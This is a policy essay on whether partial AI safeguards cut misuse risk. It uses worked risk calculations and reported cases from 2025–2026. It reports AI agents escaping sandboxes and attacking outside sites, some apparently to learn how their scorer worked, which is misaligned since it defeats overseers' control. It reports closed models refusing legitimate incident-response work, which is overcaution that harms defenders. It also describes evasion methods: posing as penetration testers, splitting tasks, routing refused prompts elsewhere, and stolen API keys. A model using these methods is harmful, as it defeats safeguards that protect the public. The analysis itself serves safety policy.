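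The policy does not cover companies, private laboratories or individuals who take no federal money. A supplier that sells to both federally funded and other customers may decide to screen everyone, but one that sells only to customers without federal funding has little reason to start. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend the rules. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) describes the Senate's version, under which the Commerce Department would require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers. NTI reports that major American suppliers have endorsed legislation covering the whole US market.

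American rules could have some effect abroad. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) discusses parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to American customers. This tipping would work through purchasing power, so it should influence a company that sells to American universities much more than one that sells only at home.

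Experts welcomed the new policy but did not expect it to be enough. 王方 (2026) reports their comments to the journal *Science* in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he was unsure that the federal agency would get the money to carry it out. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought it would make DNA harder to misuse and hoped suppliers would extend screening to all customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University called screening only one tool among many and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

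Serious attempts to make biological weapons are too rare for anyone to estimate how many attacks DNA screening has prevented, as Landes did for airport screening and hijackings. The case does show that a voluntary scheme can become partly binding while holdouts remain. But this took 16 years, and one president's order unsettled the rules that another had made.

DNA screening also has an advantage over safeguards on downloadable AI, because each order is a physical object that someone has to make and ship, and the supplier can refuse each one. Benchtop machines weaken this advantage, so the policy will require new ones to run only jobs that approved screening software has authorised. It only encourages manufacturers to take back the machines that laboratories already own. Open-weight models that people have already downloaded pose the same problem, but a laboratory machine can't be copied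 as easily as a file.

### Where the airport comparison fails

Anyone who wants to hijack an airliner has to go to one of a small number of airports guarded by the state, where officers can search and arrest passengers. The 1973 order covered every American airline. No government controls all the places where people can obtain an AI model, and a developer abroad may not be under any order. The fall in hijackings is therefore evidence about a check with nearly complete coverage, which most AI safeguards lack.

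Getting caught also has far milder consequences for a person misusing AI. A hijacker had one attempt and risked decades in prison or death. A person who asks a closed model for something dangerous may get only a refusal, and can rephrase the request many times before the company closes the account. Account monitoring helps by limiting the number of attempts, and reports to the police help by adding a penalty, but neither safeguard applies to a private copy of a model.

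A gun that gets past a checkpoint ends up on one plane, and the next hijacker needs another gun. But someone who removes the safeguards from an open-weight model can post the altered version for thousands of people to download. Kunreuther and Heal draw a similar distinction between a bomb, which can explode only once, and a computer virus, which can damage every machine on a network.

That difference greatly changes the incentive to be careful. Suppose that *L* = 1,000, *p* and *q* are both 0.1, and 49 other companies take no precautions. An airline would still pay up to about 90 to screen its own bags, because a bomb from any one careless airline will probably end up on another airline's plane. The owner of a computer on a shared network would pay less than 1 to protect it, because a virus from any of the other 49 could infect it anyway.

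Losses from hijackings are also bounded, which let Landes estimate that a hijacking would have to cost each passenger between about $77,000 and $219,000 for screening to be worthwhile. The bound was much higher than he assumed. On 11 September 2001, hijackers who had passed through airport screening killed nearly 3,000 people, most of whom were not on the planes. But even those losses were limited, and the government could strengthen cockpit doors and change its procedures before the next attack. People can accept a check on hijackings that sometimes fails because society survives the failures and can improve the check.

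## How much risk partial safeguards remove

Landes could estimate the effect of airport screening because he knew how many hijackings had occurred before it began. Nobody has a comparable count for AI misuse, so the calculations below use invented numbers. They don't measure the real risk, but they show which facts it depends on.

### A thousand attempts

Suppose people make 1,000 attempts a year to do some kind of harm with AI. They start 800 of them on models with safeguards and 200 on models without. The guarded models are more capable, so an attempt that gets their full help succeeds 2% of the time, compared with 1% on an unguarded model.

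If no model had safeguards, 16 of the 800 attempts and 2 of the 200 would succeed, for a total of 18. Suppose instead that safeguards stop 90% of the 800 attempts, and half of the people stopped switch to an unguarded model while the rest give up.

- 80 attempts get past the safeguards, and 1.6 succeed.
- 360 move to an unguarded model, and 3.6 succeed.
- 200 began on an unguarded model, and 2 succeed.

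The total is 7.2, or 60% fewer than without safeguards. The result changes a good deal with the share of people who switch and the quality of the model they switch to:

| Success rate on unguarded models | No safeguards | Nobody switches | Half switch | Everyone switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 16.4 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| 1% | 18 | 3.6 | 7.2 | 10.8 |
| 2% | 20 | 5.6 | 12.8 | 20 |

Let *B* be the number of attempts that safeguards stop, *d* the share of those that move to an unguarded model, and *g* and *u* the success rates on guarded and unguarded models. Safeguards then prevent *B*(*g* − *du*) harms, which in the main example is 720 × (0.02 − 0.5 × 0.01) = 10.8. They would prevent none if everyone switched and the unguarded model were just as good. A sceptic needs both conditions to hold, and studies of ordinary crime rarely find complete displacement.

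The reduction also depends on what share of attempts the safeguards stop and how many attempts begin on guarded models. If safeguards stop only 30% of attempts on guarded models, the total falls from 18 to 14.4. If they stop 90%, but 800 attempts begin on unguarded models and only 200 on guarded ones, the total falls from 12 to 9.3.

The example also assumes that people who give up are as dangerous as those who switch, which probably overstates how much safeguards help. Suppose the persistent half of the 800 would succeed 3% of the time on a guarded model and the casual half 1%, and that both rates halve on an unguarded one. If only the persistent people switch, 9 attempts succeed. That is a 50% reduction, even though safeguards stop as many people as before.

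In the main example, adding safeguards to other models raises unguarded models' share of successful attempts from 11% to 78%. The share rises because fewer attempts succeed using the guarded models. A reader of crime reports who saw only the 78% might wrongly conclude that safeguards had failed.

### Frequent harms and rare ones

With either 18 or 7.2 expected successes a year, the chance of at least one is above 99.9%. Safeguards against fraud therefore can't ensure a year without fraud, but they can reduce the number of victims by more than half.

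Now suppose the harm is so difficult to cause that every success rate is 100 times lower. The expected number of successes is 0.18 a year without safeguards and 0.072 with them. The chance of at least one success in a year is about 1 − e^(−*m*), where *m* is the expected number, so safeguards reduce it from 16.5% to 6.9%. That reduction would be worth a lot of money and inconvenience if the harm would kill a great many people.

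If nothing else changed for ten years, the chance of at least one such event would still be 51% with safeguards, compared with 83% without them.

### Many developers

For some dangers, it makes more sense to count developers than attempts. Suppose that each of *n* developers has a chance *p* of releasing a disastrous system in a given year, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one does so is

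1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Philosophers use the term "unilateralist's curse" for a problem that arises when many people can each take a risky step alone. Whoever most underestimates the danger is likely to take the step, even if everyone means well.

With *p* = 2%, five developers produce a 9.6% chance of disaster and 50 produce a 64% chance. A law that made 25 of the 50 perfectly safe would reduce the chance to 40%, removing somewhat more than a third of the risk. If those 25 still posed a tenth of their original risk, the chance would be about 43%. To get back to 9.6%, the law would have to make 45 of the 50 perfectly safe.

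Some developers are more dangerous than others, so it matters which ones the law binds. Suppose that five frontier developers each have a 10% chance of causing a disaster, because their systems are the most powerful, and the other 45 each have a 0.5% chance. The chance of at least one disaster is then 53%, and a law that makes only the five safe reduces it to 20%. If most of the danger came from the other 45 instead, the same law would reduce the risk only a little.

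The formula's assumption that systems fail independently is also doubtful. Developers copy one another's methods, so many of their systems may share a flaw and fail together. Shared flaws make the chance of at least one disaster lower than the formula gives, but a disaster could then involve many systems at once.

### Misuse on a closed service

Records of actual misuse are too patchy to supply the missing numbers, but they offer some check on them. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude Code, its programming agent, for a large espionage campaign. The Blaze's *Unprecedented AI company documents startling discovery after thwarting sophisticated cyberattack* quotes the company's view that the hackers were a "Chinese-sponsored group" and needed little human intervention. According to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*, they first had to trick Claude into treating the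 work as an ordinary penetration test, in which a company pays people to look for weaknesses in its own systems.

The safeguards made the hackers lie but did not stop them. Their reasons for choosing Claude aren't public. Models without safeguards were already available, and a state-backed group could presumably have run one, so the most likely reason is that Claude was better at the work.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Five involve biological research that could also support weapons. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, but the cases give unusually good evidence of what people do when a filter stops them.

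A reseller gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic does not sell it. Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible. The reseller had already built a fallback that sent requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the reseller was back within days. It then began routing biology prompts to more permissive models, and its developers added a test that failed if a forbidden prompt reached Claude. Claude wrote much of that code. Displacement to other models was nearly complete for the reseller's customers and required no effort from them.

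Filters on the stronger Claude models blocked a bird flu researcher's work, so the researcher spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of the weakest Claude models. The filters did not end the project, but Anthropic judged that the help from the weaker models was mostly clerical and much less useful than a stronger model's would have been.

Filters did little in the other three cases. A customer of another reseller used the more capable Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The filters allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. Two researchers redesigning toxins also met few obstacles, because Anthropic built the filters mainly to keep novices from making known weapons. The company concluded that filters cannot reliably identify a scientist's intent, and that it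 should offer its models' strongest biological abilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked.

### How many attempts safeguards stop

The 90% in the first calculation is realistic for some requests and much too high for others. Claude refused nine in ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building malware. The safeguards worked less consistently when the user split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks. Members of a weapons group in Yemen used the same method to get help with software for guided rockets, and they came back to ask Claude why one rocket test had apparently failed. Claude did block many of their requests, though.

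Filters on individual messages did almost nothing to stop a Chinese company that ran more than 20 fake dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 Claude personas talked to at least 25,000 people who thought they were talking to humans. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, so only someone who looked at the whole operation could see the deception.

*Keep going bro, you've got this*, Cisco Talos' analysis of files that attackers left behind, is more pessimistic. It found that most of the attackers got models to comply without sophisticated techniques. But someone who gives up after a refusal produces no malware for Talos to find, so the sample leaves out many of those whom safeguards stopped. Talos also found that novices achieved little even when the model complied, while advanced users built impressive tools. This supports the suspicion that the people who persist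 are the more dangerous ones.

Other hackers used Claude because they had stolen access to it. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands money for it, took AI access keys from their victims and switched to those keys for their own attacks. This gave them a strong model at someone else's expense, and their activity appeared under the legitimate owner's name. Safeguards can't remove these advantages for people willing to steal access.

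Anthropic banned the accounts it found in these cases, but bans have a limited effect on systems that already exist. A consultant used Claude to write surveillance software covering about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. The finished system runs on local models, so closing the consultant's account ended the programming help but left the surveillance in place.

Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. This may be because their safeguards are stronger, but Mythos has also had far fewer users than the older models. Anthropic also chose which cases to publish, and it benefits commercially when closed services look responsible, although several of these cases are unflattering to it.

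### Attackers who chose DeepSeek

In October 2026, the security company CrowdStrike described an attack by Vapor Panda, a Chinese-linked espionage group, on more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days. The group mostly used DeepSeek, a model its developer lets anyone download, along with another commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) lists foreign ministries, American defence companies and telecoms providers among the targets. A person chose the targets and intervened at important points, while a main agent divided the work among other agents.

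CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers were active inside nine organisations. It told the news site CyberScoop that they had compromised about 140, including less certain cases, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). A human hacker typically sends up to 40 commands an hour, while this system could send more than 1,500. A success rate of about 70% is far above the 1% in the first calculation. The group did not need a frontier model because it was experienced and was attacking ordinary organisations with familiar techniques.

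The attackers used ARTEX, free software that turns a language model into a team of hacking agents. It can connect to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and many other companies (iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*), so its users had a choice, and they mostly chose Chinese models. In an alert on 13 November, the FBI said DeepSeek's "Flash" models were popular because they were capable, cheap, and showed a "lack of observable guardrails" when users described an attack as penetration testing (The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026)).

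The FBI's explanation doesn't show how much the missing guardrails mattered. Many attackers might have chosen DeepSeek because it is much cheaper than Claude, even if Claude had refused nothing. Those attackers would be among the 200 who start on an unguarded model, so Claude's safeguards would have neither stopped them nor pushed them to another model.

A low price per request matters mainly to people who pay a company to run the model, so some of these attackers were probably using a hosted service, which could have monitored them and closed their accounts. In the same period, Amazon found a campaign that used stolen AI keys to pay for its search for more keys, so other hosts could have noticed misuse too. Some protection was missing because service providers chose not to provide it, which had nothing to do with downloadable weights.

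ARTEX itself was much harder to withdraw. Its developer took the original code offline on 8 October after reports of abuse, but Vapor Panda started using it on 17 October. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* describes an earlier, less alarming case, in which a man in Zhuhai ran attacks with DeepSeek and barely used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Unit 42, the research team that found him, saw signs that he was testing various models to find the ones he preferred. DeepSeek searched for targets and launched attacks by itself, but ordinary login settings blocked three of its attempts. The man stole data through manual attacks and did not fully compromise any target.

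Hackers also combine models. The security company Deepwatch reports that suspected Chinese state hackers used DeepSeek to plan an attack and Claude Code to carry out the commands. Customers of a service may not know which model they are using. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and returned Claude's answers as if they came from its own model, Kimi. If so, some people who thought they had left Claude were still using it, and Anthropic could still see what they asked.

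People blocked by the safeguards on one closed model can also turn to another closed model. Anthropic says that Z.ai tried to copy Fable's hacking skills before releasing GLM-5.3, but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Z.ai's staff then turned to the older Opus 4.6 and a leading model from another American company, because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

Two more invented examples suggest how much the risk removed can vary with the attacker. For novices, suppose that 900 of 1,000 attempts begin on guarded models, safeguards stop 90% of those, and only one in ten of the people stopped switches to an unguarded model. If attempts that aren't stopped succeed 2% of the time on guarded models and 0.5% on unguarded ones, safeguards cut successful attempts from 18.5 to 2.7. For organised hackers, suppose that 200 of 1,000 attempts begin on guarded models, safeguards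 stop half of those, and everyone stopped switches to an unguarded model that is nearly as good. With success rates of 2% and 1.5%, the total falls only from 16 to 15.5, so the sceptic would be almost right about these hackers.

### Misuse that nobody counts

Counting known cases of misuse would make Claude look more dangerous than it is, because Anthropic searches its own service for misuse and publishes some of what it finds. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026) and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026, update). These figures don't measure attempted attacks, since Anthropic bans accounts for many reasons, including use from a forbidden country. But no developer could produce even this much information about copies of a model that people run privately.

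Suppose people misuse a closed model and a downloaded model 100 times each. If investigators discover half of the closed-model cases and one in twenty of the downloaded-model cases, the public record contains 50 cases involving the closed model and 5 involving the downloaded one.

Investigators usually learn about private misuse from its victims or from an attacker's mistakes. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of Vapor Panda's instructions, so it could identify the model the group used. Fraud leaves less evidence, since investigators can rarely tell what wrote a scam letter. With synthetic child sexual abuse material, the police may find the pictures but have no record of the requests. People who make it have a reason to choose an open-weight image generator, because they can alter it and run it in private.

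Developers of open-weight models may not look very hard either. Mindgard, a company that tests AI security, took a week to get Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 to produce instructions for bombs and chemical weapons. Mindgard told Moonshot but had received no reply when CBS News reported the case.

Open models are undercounted, so they may cause more harm than anyone knows, which supports the sceptic's case. But people who give up after a closed model refuses them also mostly go unseen, and they are the main evidence that safeguards work.

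### Intrusions by the developers' own agents

Displacement does not affect the harm that a developer's own system does without a malicious user. In the summer of 2026, according to Ding and Anderson, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their models had escaped security controls and attacked other organisations' websites. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined the break-in at Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the program that scored their test worked. Anthropic's models breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests.

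In a test at the UK's AI Security Institute, Moonshot's Kimi K3 also broke out of its test environment, but it did not try to attack other companies' websites. This is not strong evidence that K3 is safer, because the models took different tests and had different opportunities.

These incidents are a reason to improve developers' safeguards, and not to treat developers who have them as harmless when calculating risk. When OpenAI keeps an agent inside its sandbox, the risk from that agent does not move to a competitor. A company that halves the chance of its agents breaking into somebody's network halves that danger, whatever Chinese developers or criminals do. Sceptics who call safeguards futile because others won't adopt them overlook the harm that careful companies can cause.

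### Ways that safeguards could backfire

Partial safeguards would be worse than none if people trusted them too much. In the first calculation, safeguards reduce successful attempts from 18 to 7.2, so the benefit would disappear if false confidence made each attempt 2.5 times as likely to succeed. That could happen if banks stopped phoning customers about large payments because they believed AI companies had dealt with fraud.

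The summer's intrusions are a real example of misplaced confidence in a safeguard. A developer would hardly have let hacking agents run freely unless it believed its sandbox was secure, so a faulty sandbox can be more dangerous than having no sandbox and skipping the test. The remedy is to test safeguards and publish their failures, so that developers and customers know roughly how often a filter fails and can keep their other precautions.

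Another worry is that safeguards burden only careful companies. Refusals affect honest users too, as Hugging Face's investigators discovered, and some customers will move to a careless developer if refusals annoy them.

Suppose that so many customers leave that only 500 of the 1,000 harmful attempts begin on guarded models. If the other assumptions stay the same, 8.25 attempts succeed, which is more than 7.2 but still far fewer than 18. Even if everyone moved to unguarded models, only 10 would succeed, because those models are less capable.

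Migration does more damage if the careless developers use the extra income to improve their models. But if 500 attempts start on each side, the success rate of attempts using the careless developers' models would have to rise from 1% to more than 2.3% before safeguards did net harm. Those developers would have to overtake the careful companies, which is possible over several years but would require a very large shift of customers. Migration also does a smaller harm, because people who leave a monitored service take the evidence of their plans elsewhere.

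Regulation can also burden careful developers, if a government applies strict rules to its own companies and none to foreign ones. By the same arithmetic, such rules backfire only if they greatly improve the unguarded alternative, so a government should worry more about rules that drive away many ordinary customers than about rules that stop a few dangerous requests.

### The climber and the chalk

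In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue from the case of a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not keep her from falling eventually, so it is kinder to refuse it and let her break a few bones now.

They apply the same reasoning to AI in four premises:

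1. A safety failure is certain to happen at some point. By this they mean an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety measures are likely to make AI more powerful by the time of that first failure.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

The argument's conclusion is that people should not make AI safer. The philosophers present this as a puzzle and ask which premise the reader would reject. The argument does not apply to a lock on a front door, because installing a lock does not make burglars more powerful.

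Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safeguards would improve faster than the danger grows. Every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment. Near-perfect safety also needs precision that destruction doesn't, much as hitting the centre of a dartboard is far harder than hitting the wall. Using AI to improve safeguards might only let them roughly keep pace with the danger, and falling behind even briefly could be enough for disaster.

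Their reasoning is valid, but its conclusion depends on counting only the first failure and waiting for it indefinitely. Suppose that a failure this year would do 1 unit of harm, and that the harm from a failure grows by 20% a year as AI becomes more powerful. Safeguards reduce the yearly chance of failure from 50% to 25%. The expected harm is then:

| What the calculation counts | 50% chance a year | 25% chance a year |
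|---|---|---|
| The first failure, however long it takes | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| The first failure, if the danger ends after five years | 1.15 | 1.02 |
| Every failure in five years | 3.72 | 1.86 |

In the top row, safeguards double the expected harm, as the philosophers say. Safeguards reduce the expected harm if people have a reasonable chance of getting through a dangerous period without a failure. They also reduce it if developers carry on after each disaster, because a small early disaster then does not prevent a larger one later.

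A defender of the argument could reply that an early disaster would frighten people into stopping, or at least teach them something. Smaller failures can do some of that without killing 10,000 people. The 2026 intrusions caused no reported deaths, but they led to calls for stricter safety checks and more secure testing.

The argument also treats AI as a single climber, but there are many AI systems, and some developers have refused safeguards. If the sceptic is right that these holdouts will soon build dangerous systems, the first serious failure may well come from one of them, in which case safeguards at other companies will do little to postpone it. So it is hard to argue both that holdouts make safeguards useless and that safeguards are dangerous because they delay the first disaster.

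## What the delay before others catch up is worth

Open-weight models match most frontier abilities within four to eight months, so a safeguard on a frontier model cannot keep a dangerous ability from attackers for long. That delay may be enough if people use it to repair the weakness that the attackers would exploit. A bank that has fixed a flaw in its software no longer has to worry about models that can find that flaw, whoever built them. But in some fields, repairs take much longer than four to eight months.

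### The adaptation buffer

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner named this period the "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). It begins when people can clearly foresee a dangerous ability and ends when the ability is widely available.

Like the critics of licensing, Toner argues that governments cannot permanently keep a given ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, out of the wrong hands as its cost falls. She compares this to a world where building a nuclear bomb took less uranium each year, until the traces in a large plot of land were enough. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that controls on real nuclear weapons have been extremely expensive, but work to some extent because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck.

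Toner favours short delays. Developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping a new ability private for longer, and researchers can do so by forecasting the ability sooner. During that time, governments could help power and water companies prepare for attacks, and security companies could build the best models into their products before attackers get anything similar.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, offer a way to sort such measures. They divide the path to harm into five stages. Someone develops an ability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use does some initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Safeguards on models act at the first two stages. Adaptation acts at the other three:

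| Kind of measure | What it does | Against scam emails that steal company secrets | Against cyberattacks on a power grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Makes the dangerous use harder or riskier | Keep staff contact details private | Agree with other countries to prosecute attackers |
| Defence | Stops the use from succeeding | Train staff, and require a colleague's approval to open sensitive files | Find and repair software flaws, and share warnings |
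| Remedy | Limits the damage after a success | Plant false documents among the real ones | Give hospitals backup power, and rehearse restarting the grid |

Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as a society's capacity to keep identifying new risks, choosing a response to each, carrying it out and checking whether it worked. They mention that society took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. A buffer of several months is very short by comparison.

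### Comparing the two clocks

Suppose attackers get an ability *L* months after defenders do, and defenders need *R* months to repair the weakness. If *R* is longer than *L*, people are exposed for *R* − *L* months.

If the repair takes 9 months, a 5-month lag leaves 4 months of exposure and an 8-month lag leaves 1. If the repair takes 36 months, the same lags leave 31 and 28 months. The longer lag cuts exposure by 3 months in both cases, which is three-quarters of the exposure in the first case but less than a tenth in the second.

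These figures assume that defenders start at once. If they wait for the first attack, they are exposed for the full *R* months, and the delay only makes that exposure start later. If no repair is possible, the delay only postpones the harm.

Attackers also need time to learn to use a new model. In June 2026, a researcher quoted in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) said that much of the AI-written attack software seen so far was not very good, and that criminals were not yet skilled enough with AI to achieve their ambitions. This gives defenders somewhat more time than the lag alone. But Toner warns that a new technique could suddenly make already downloaded models much better at hacking.

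### A head start with Mythos Preview

The best test of the idea so far began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually good at finding software flaws and turning them into attacks. The company did not think anyone had safeguards strong enough for a public release, so it gave the model to about 50 organisations to check their own software. ActiveState, a software company, lists Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among them. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

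Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical in severity within a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws while testing the model on one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. One flaw it found was in wolfSSL, encryption software that billions of devices use. The flaw would have let an attacker run a fake bank website that looked perfectly legitimate. The project has since fixed it.

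Most of the other open-source flaws have yet to be fixed. Volunteers maintain many of these projects, and each report has to be checked before anyone writes a patch (a code change that removes the flaw). Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch. Maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported, and the average presumably covers only finished patches, so it leaves out the slowest repairs. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

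The programme's public dashboard covers flaws of every severity. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded its first figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives the later ones:

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
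| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers patched 532 flaws in those 164 days, or a little over three a day. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws. The company's models had also flagged almost 38,000 possible flaws, and outside experts had not reviewed most of them.

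The real position may be better than this, because some flaws matter little, some patches go unannounced, and maintainers have had only a few weeks to deal with the newest reports. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Claude had rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same flaws. Garrity, whose company sells information about software flaws, also found that Anthropic's detailed records listed 202 fixes when its dashboard showed 421.

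However, a patch protects only the users who install it. In June, the security expert Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. Anthropic had a reason to withhold details, since describing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers, but withholding them also made the programme hard for outsiders to check.

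Companies can repair their own code much faster. Business customers of Claude Security, a product based on Anthropic's public models, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Their staff can change the code directly, without reporting the flaw to a volunteer and waiting for a fix. The head start was therefore worth a great deal to a company like Mozilla and much less to projects with few people to fix flaws.

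### When the lead ran out

Anthropic predicted in June that other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August, less than five months after Glasswing began. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports a test in which models attacked the software that runs web programs in Chrome. GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. This is one test by a competitor, and Epoch AI estimates the lag in hacking at six to seven months. Either delay is far shorter than the time needed to clear the open-source backlog.

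Publishing a fix also gives attackers information. GLM-5.3, for example, turned Firefox fixes into attacks. Anthropic gave a smaller version of GLM-5.3 public information about a recent Chrome flaw and another known flaw, and the model combined them into a working attack for $20.40. This took eight hours of work by the model and 20 minutes of human attention. Users who put off installing updates now have less time to do so before they can be attacked.

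Z.ai's security reviews and warnings before it released GLM-5.3 gave defenders about two weeks, counted from the model's announcement on 14 August. According to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*, Chinese security teams working with Z.ai had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, and Z.ai was notifying those projects. On 18 August, Z.ai's public register still listed 2,383 of these flaws as under embargo, with their details kept secret, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

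Two weeks is a short time to repair flaws. By convention, people who report a flaw give the maintainers 90 days before making it public. If the projects that Z.ai warned repaired their flaws no faster than those Anthropic warned, most of the flaws were still there when the weights came out. The warnings were useful anyway, because maintainers can't repair a flaw they don't know about, but a longer delay would have made them more useful.

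Z.ai defended its approach by arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too, according to The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. Anthropic partly agrees. In June, when Glasswing had about 200 members, it said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best tools.

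### Why biology takes longer

Copying a software patch costs almost nothing once it has been written, but a vaccine has to be designed for a particular pathogen, tested on people for safety and effectiveness, mass-produced and injected into people one at a time. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes covid-19 in January 2020, and regulators first authorised fully tested vaccines that December. That was exceptionally fast, yet much of the world waited far longer for a first dose. Amodei had this experience in mind when he said that defending against an engineered virus would take several years at best.

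Some protection does not depend on knowing the pathogen in advance. A good respirator mask filters airborne germs whether they come from a laboratory or a market, and governments can stockpile masks. Laboratories can routinely test patients or sewage for unfamiliar pathogens, which would give earlier warning of an outbreak. Toner also suggests factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine, and research on treatments that work against many viruses. Masks could be ready within months, but a network of laboratories needs staff and equipment, and scientists have been trying for decades to make a universal flu vaccine.

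The capability lag is therefore too short to prepare for biological attacks, so preparation has to begin earlier, based on a forecast. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had said its models were close to doing so. Preparation has been slow since then. The new American rules on DNA orders will not take full effect until October 2027.

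### The July 2026 dispute over who gains

A head start helps defenders only if a capability is more useful to attackers than to defenders when both have it. This condition was at issue in July 2026, when reports suggested that American officials might stop US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft organised an open letter, dated 24 July, opposing such restrictions. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies supporting it by early August, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later than most, OpenAI.

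The letter claims that closed models can be breached or misused, or can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. It also claims that open weights let many researchers look for flaws and develop safeguards, and that defenders need models comparable to the attackers' to detect, simulate and respond to attacks.

Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic three days later. He agreed that open weights spread the economic benefits of AI, increase competition and give customers more control. He said Anthropic had never asked for a ban on them, and that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop attackers, because attackers are rarely legitimate American businesses. But he rejected the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than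 attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely.

Amodei wanted to settle the question with evidence. He proposed requiring every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to pass tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Weaker models would be exempt. The tests would need to apply worldwide, and he thought China might cooperate at least on biological weapons, because they threaten it too.

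Both sides had money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while Nvidia and Amazon sell chips and computing power to people who run open ones.

Glasswing gives some evidence for Amodei's view, at least when an ability is new. If Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's weights in April, attackers could have started looking for the same flaws on the same day as the maintainers. An attacker needs only one exploitable flaw, while maintainers have to fix all the dangerous ones and get users to install the patches. The signatories have a better case later, when attackers have a comparable model anyway and restricting access mainly leaves small organisations without one.

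### Safeguards that hinder defenders

The best evidence for the letter comes from Hugging Face's investigation of the break-in by OpenAI's agents. CBS News reports that Claude Opus and Fable were among the closed models that refused to analyse the malicious code, because their safeguards misclassified the investigators' work as an attempted attack. The investigators then used GLM-5.2, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

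Delays of this kind are harmful during an attack, and the attackers did not face the same obstacle. Anthropic has a programme that lets verified security professionals use its models without some of the safeguards. That helps a company that has already enrolled, but a hospital that discovers a break-in at night may not have time to apply.

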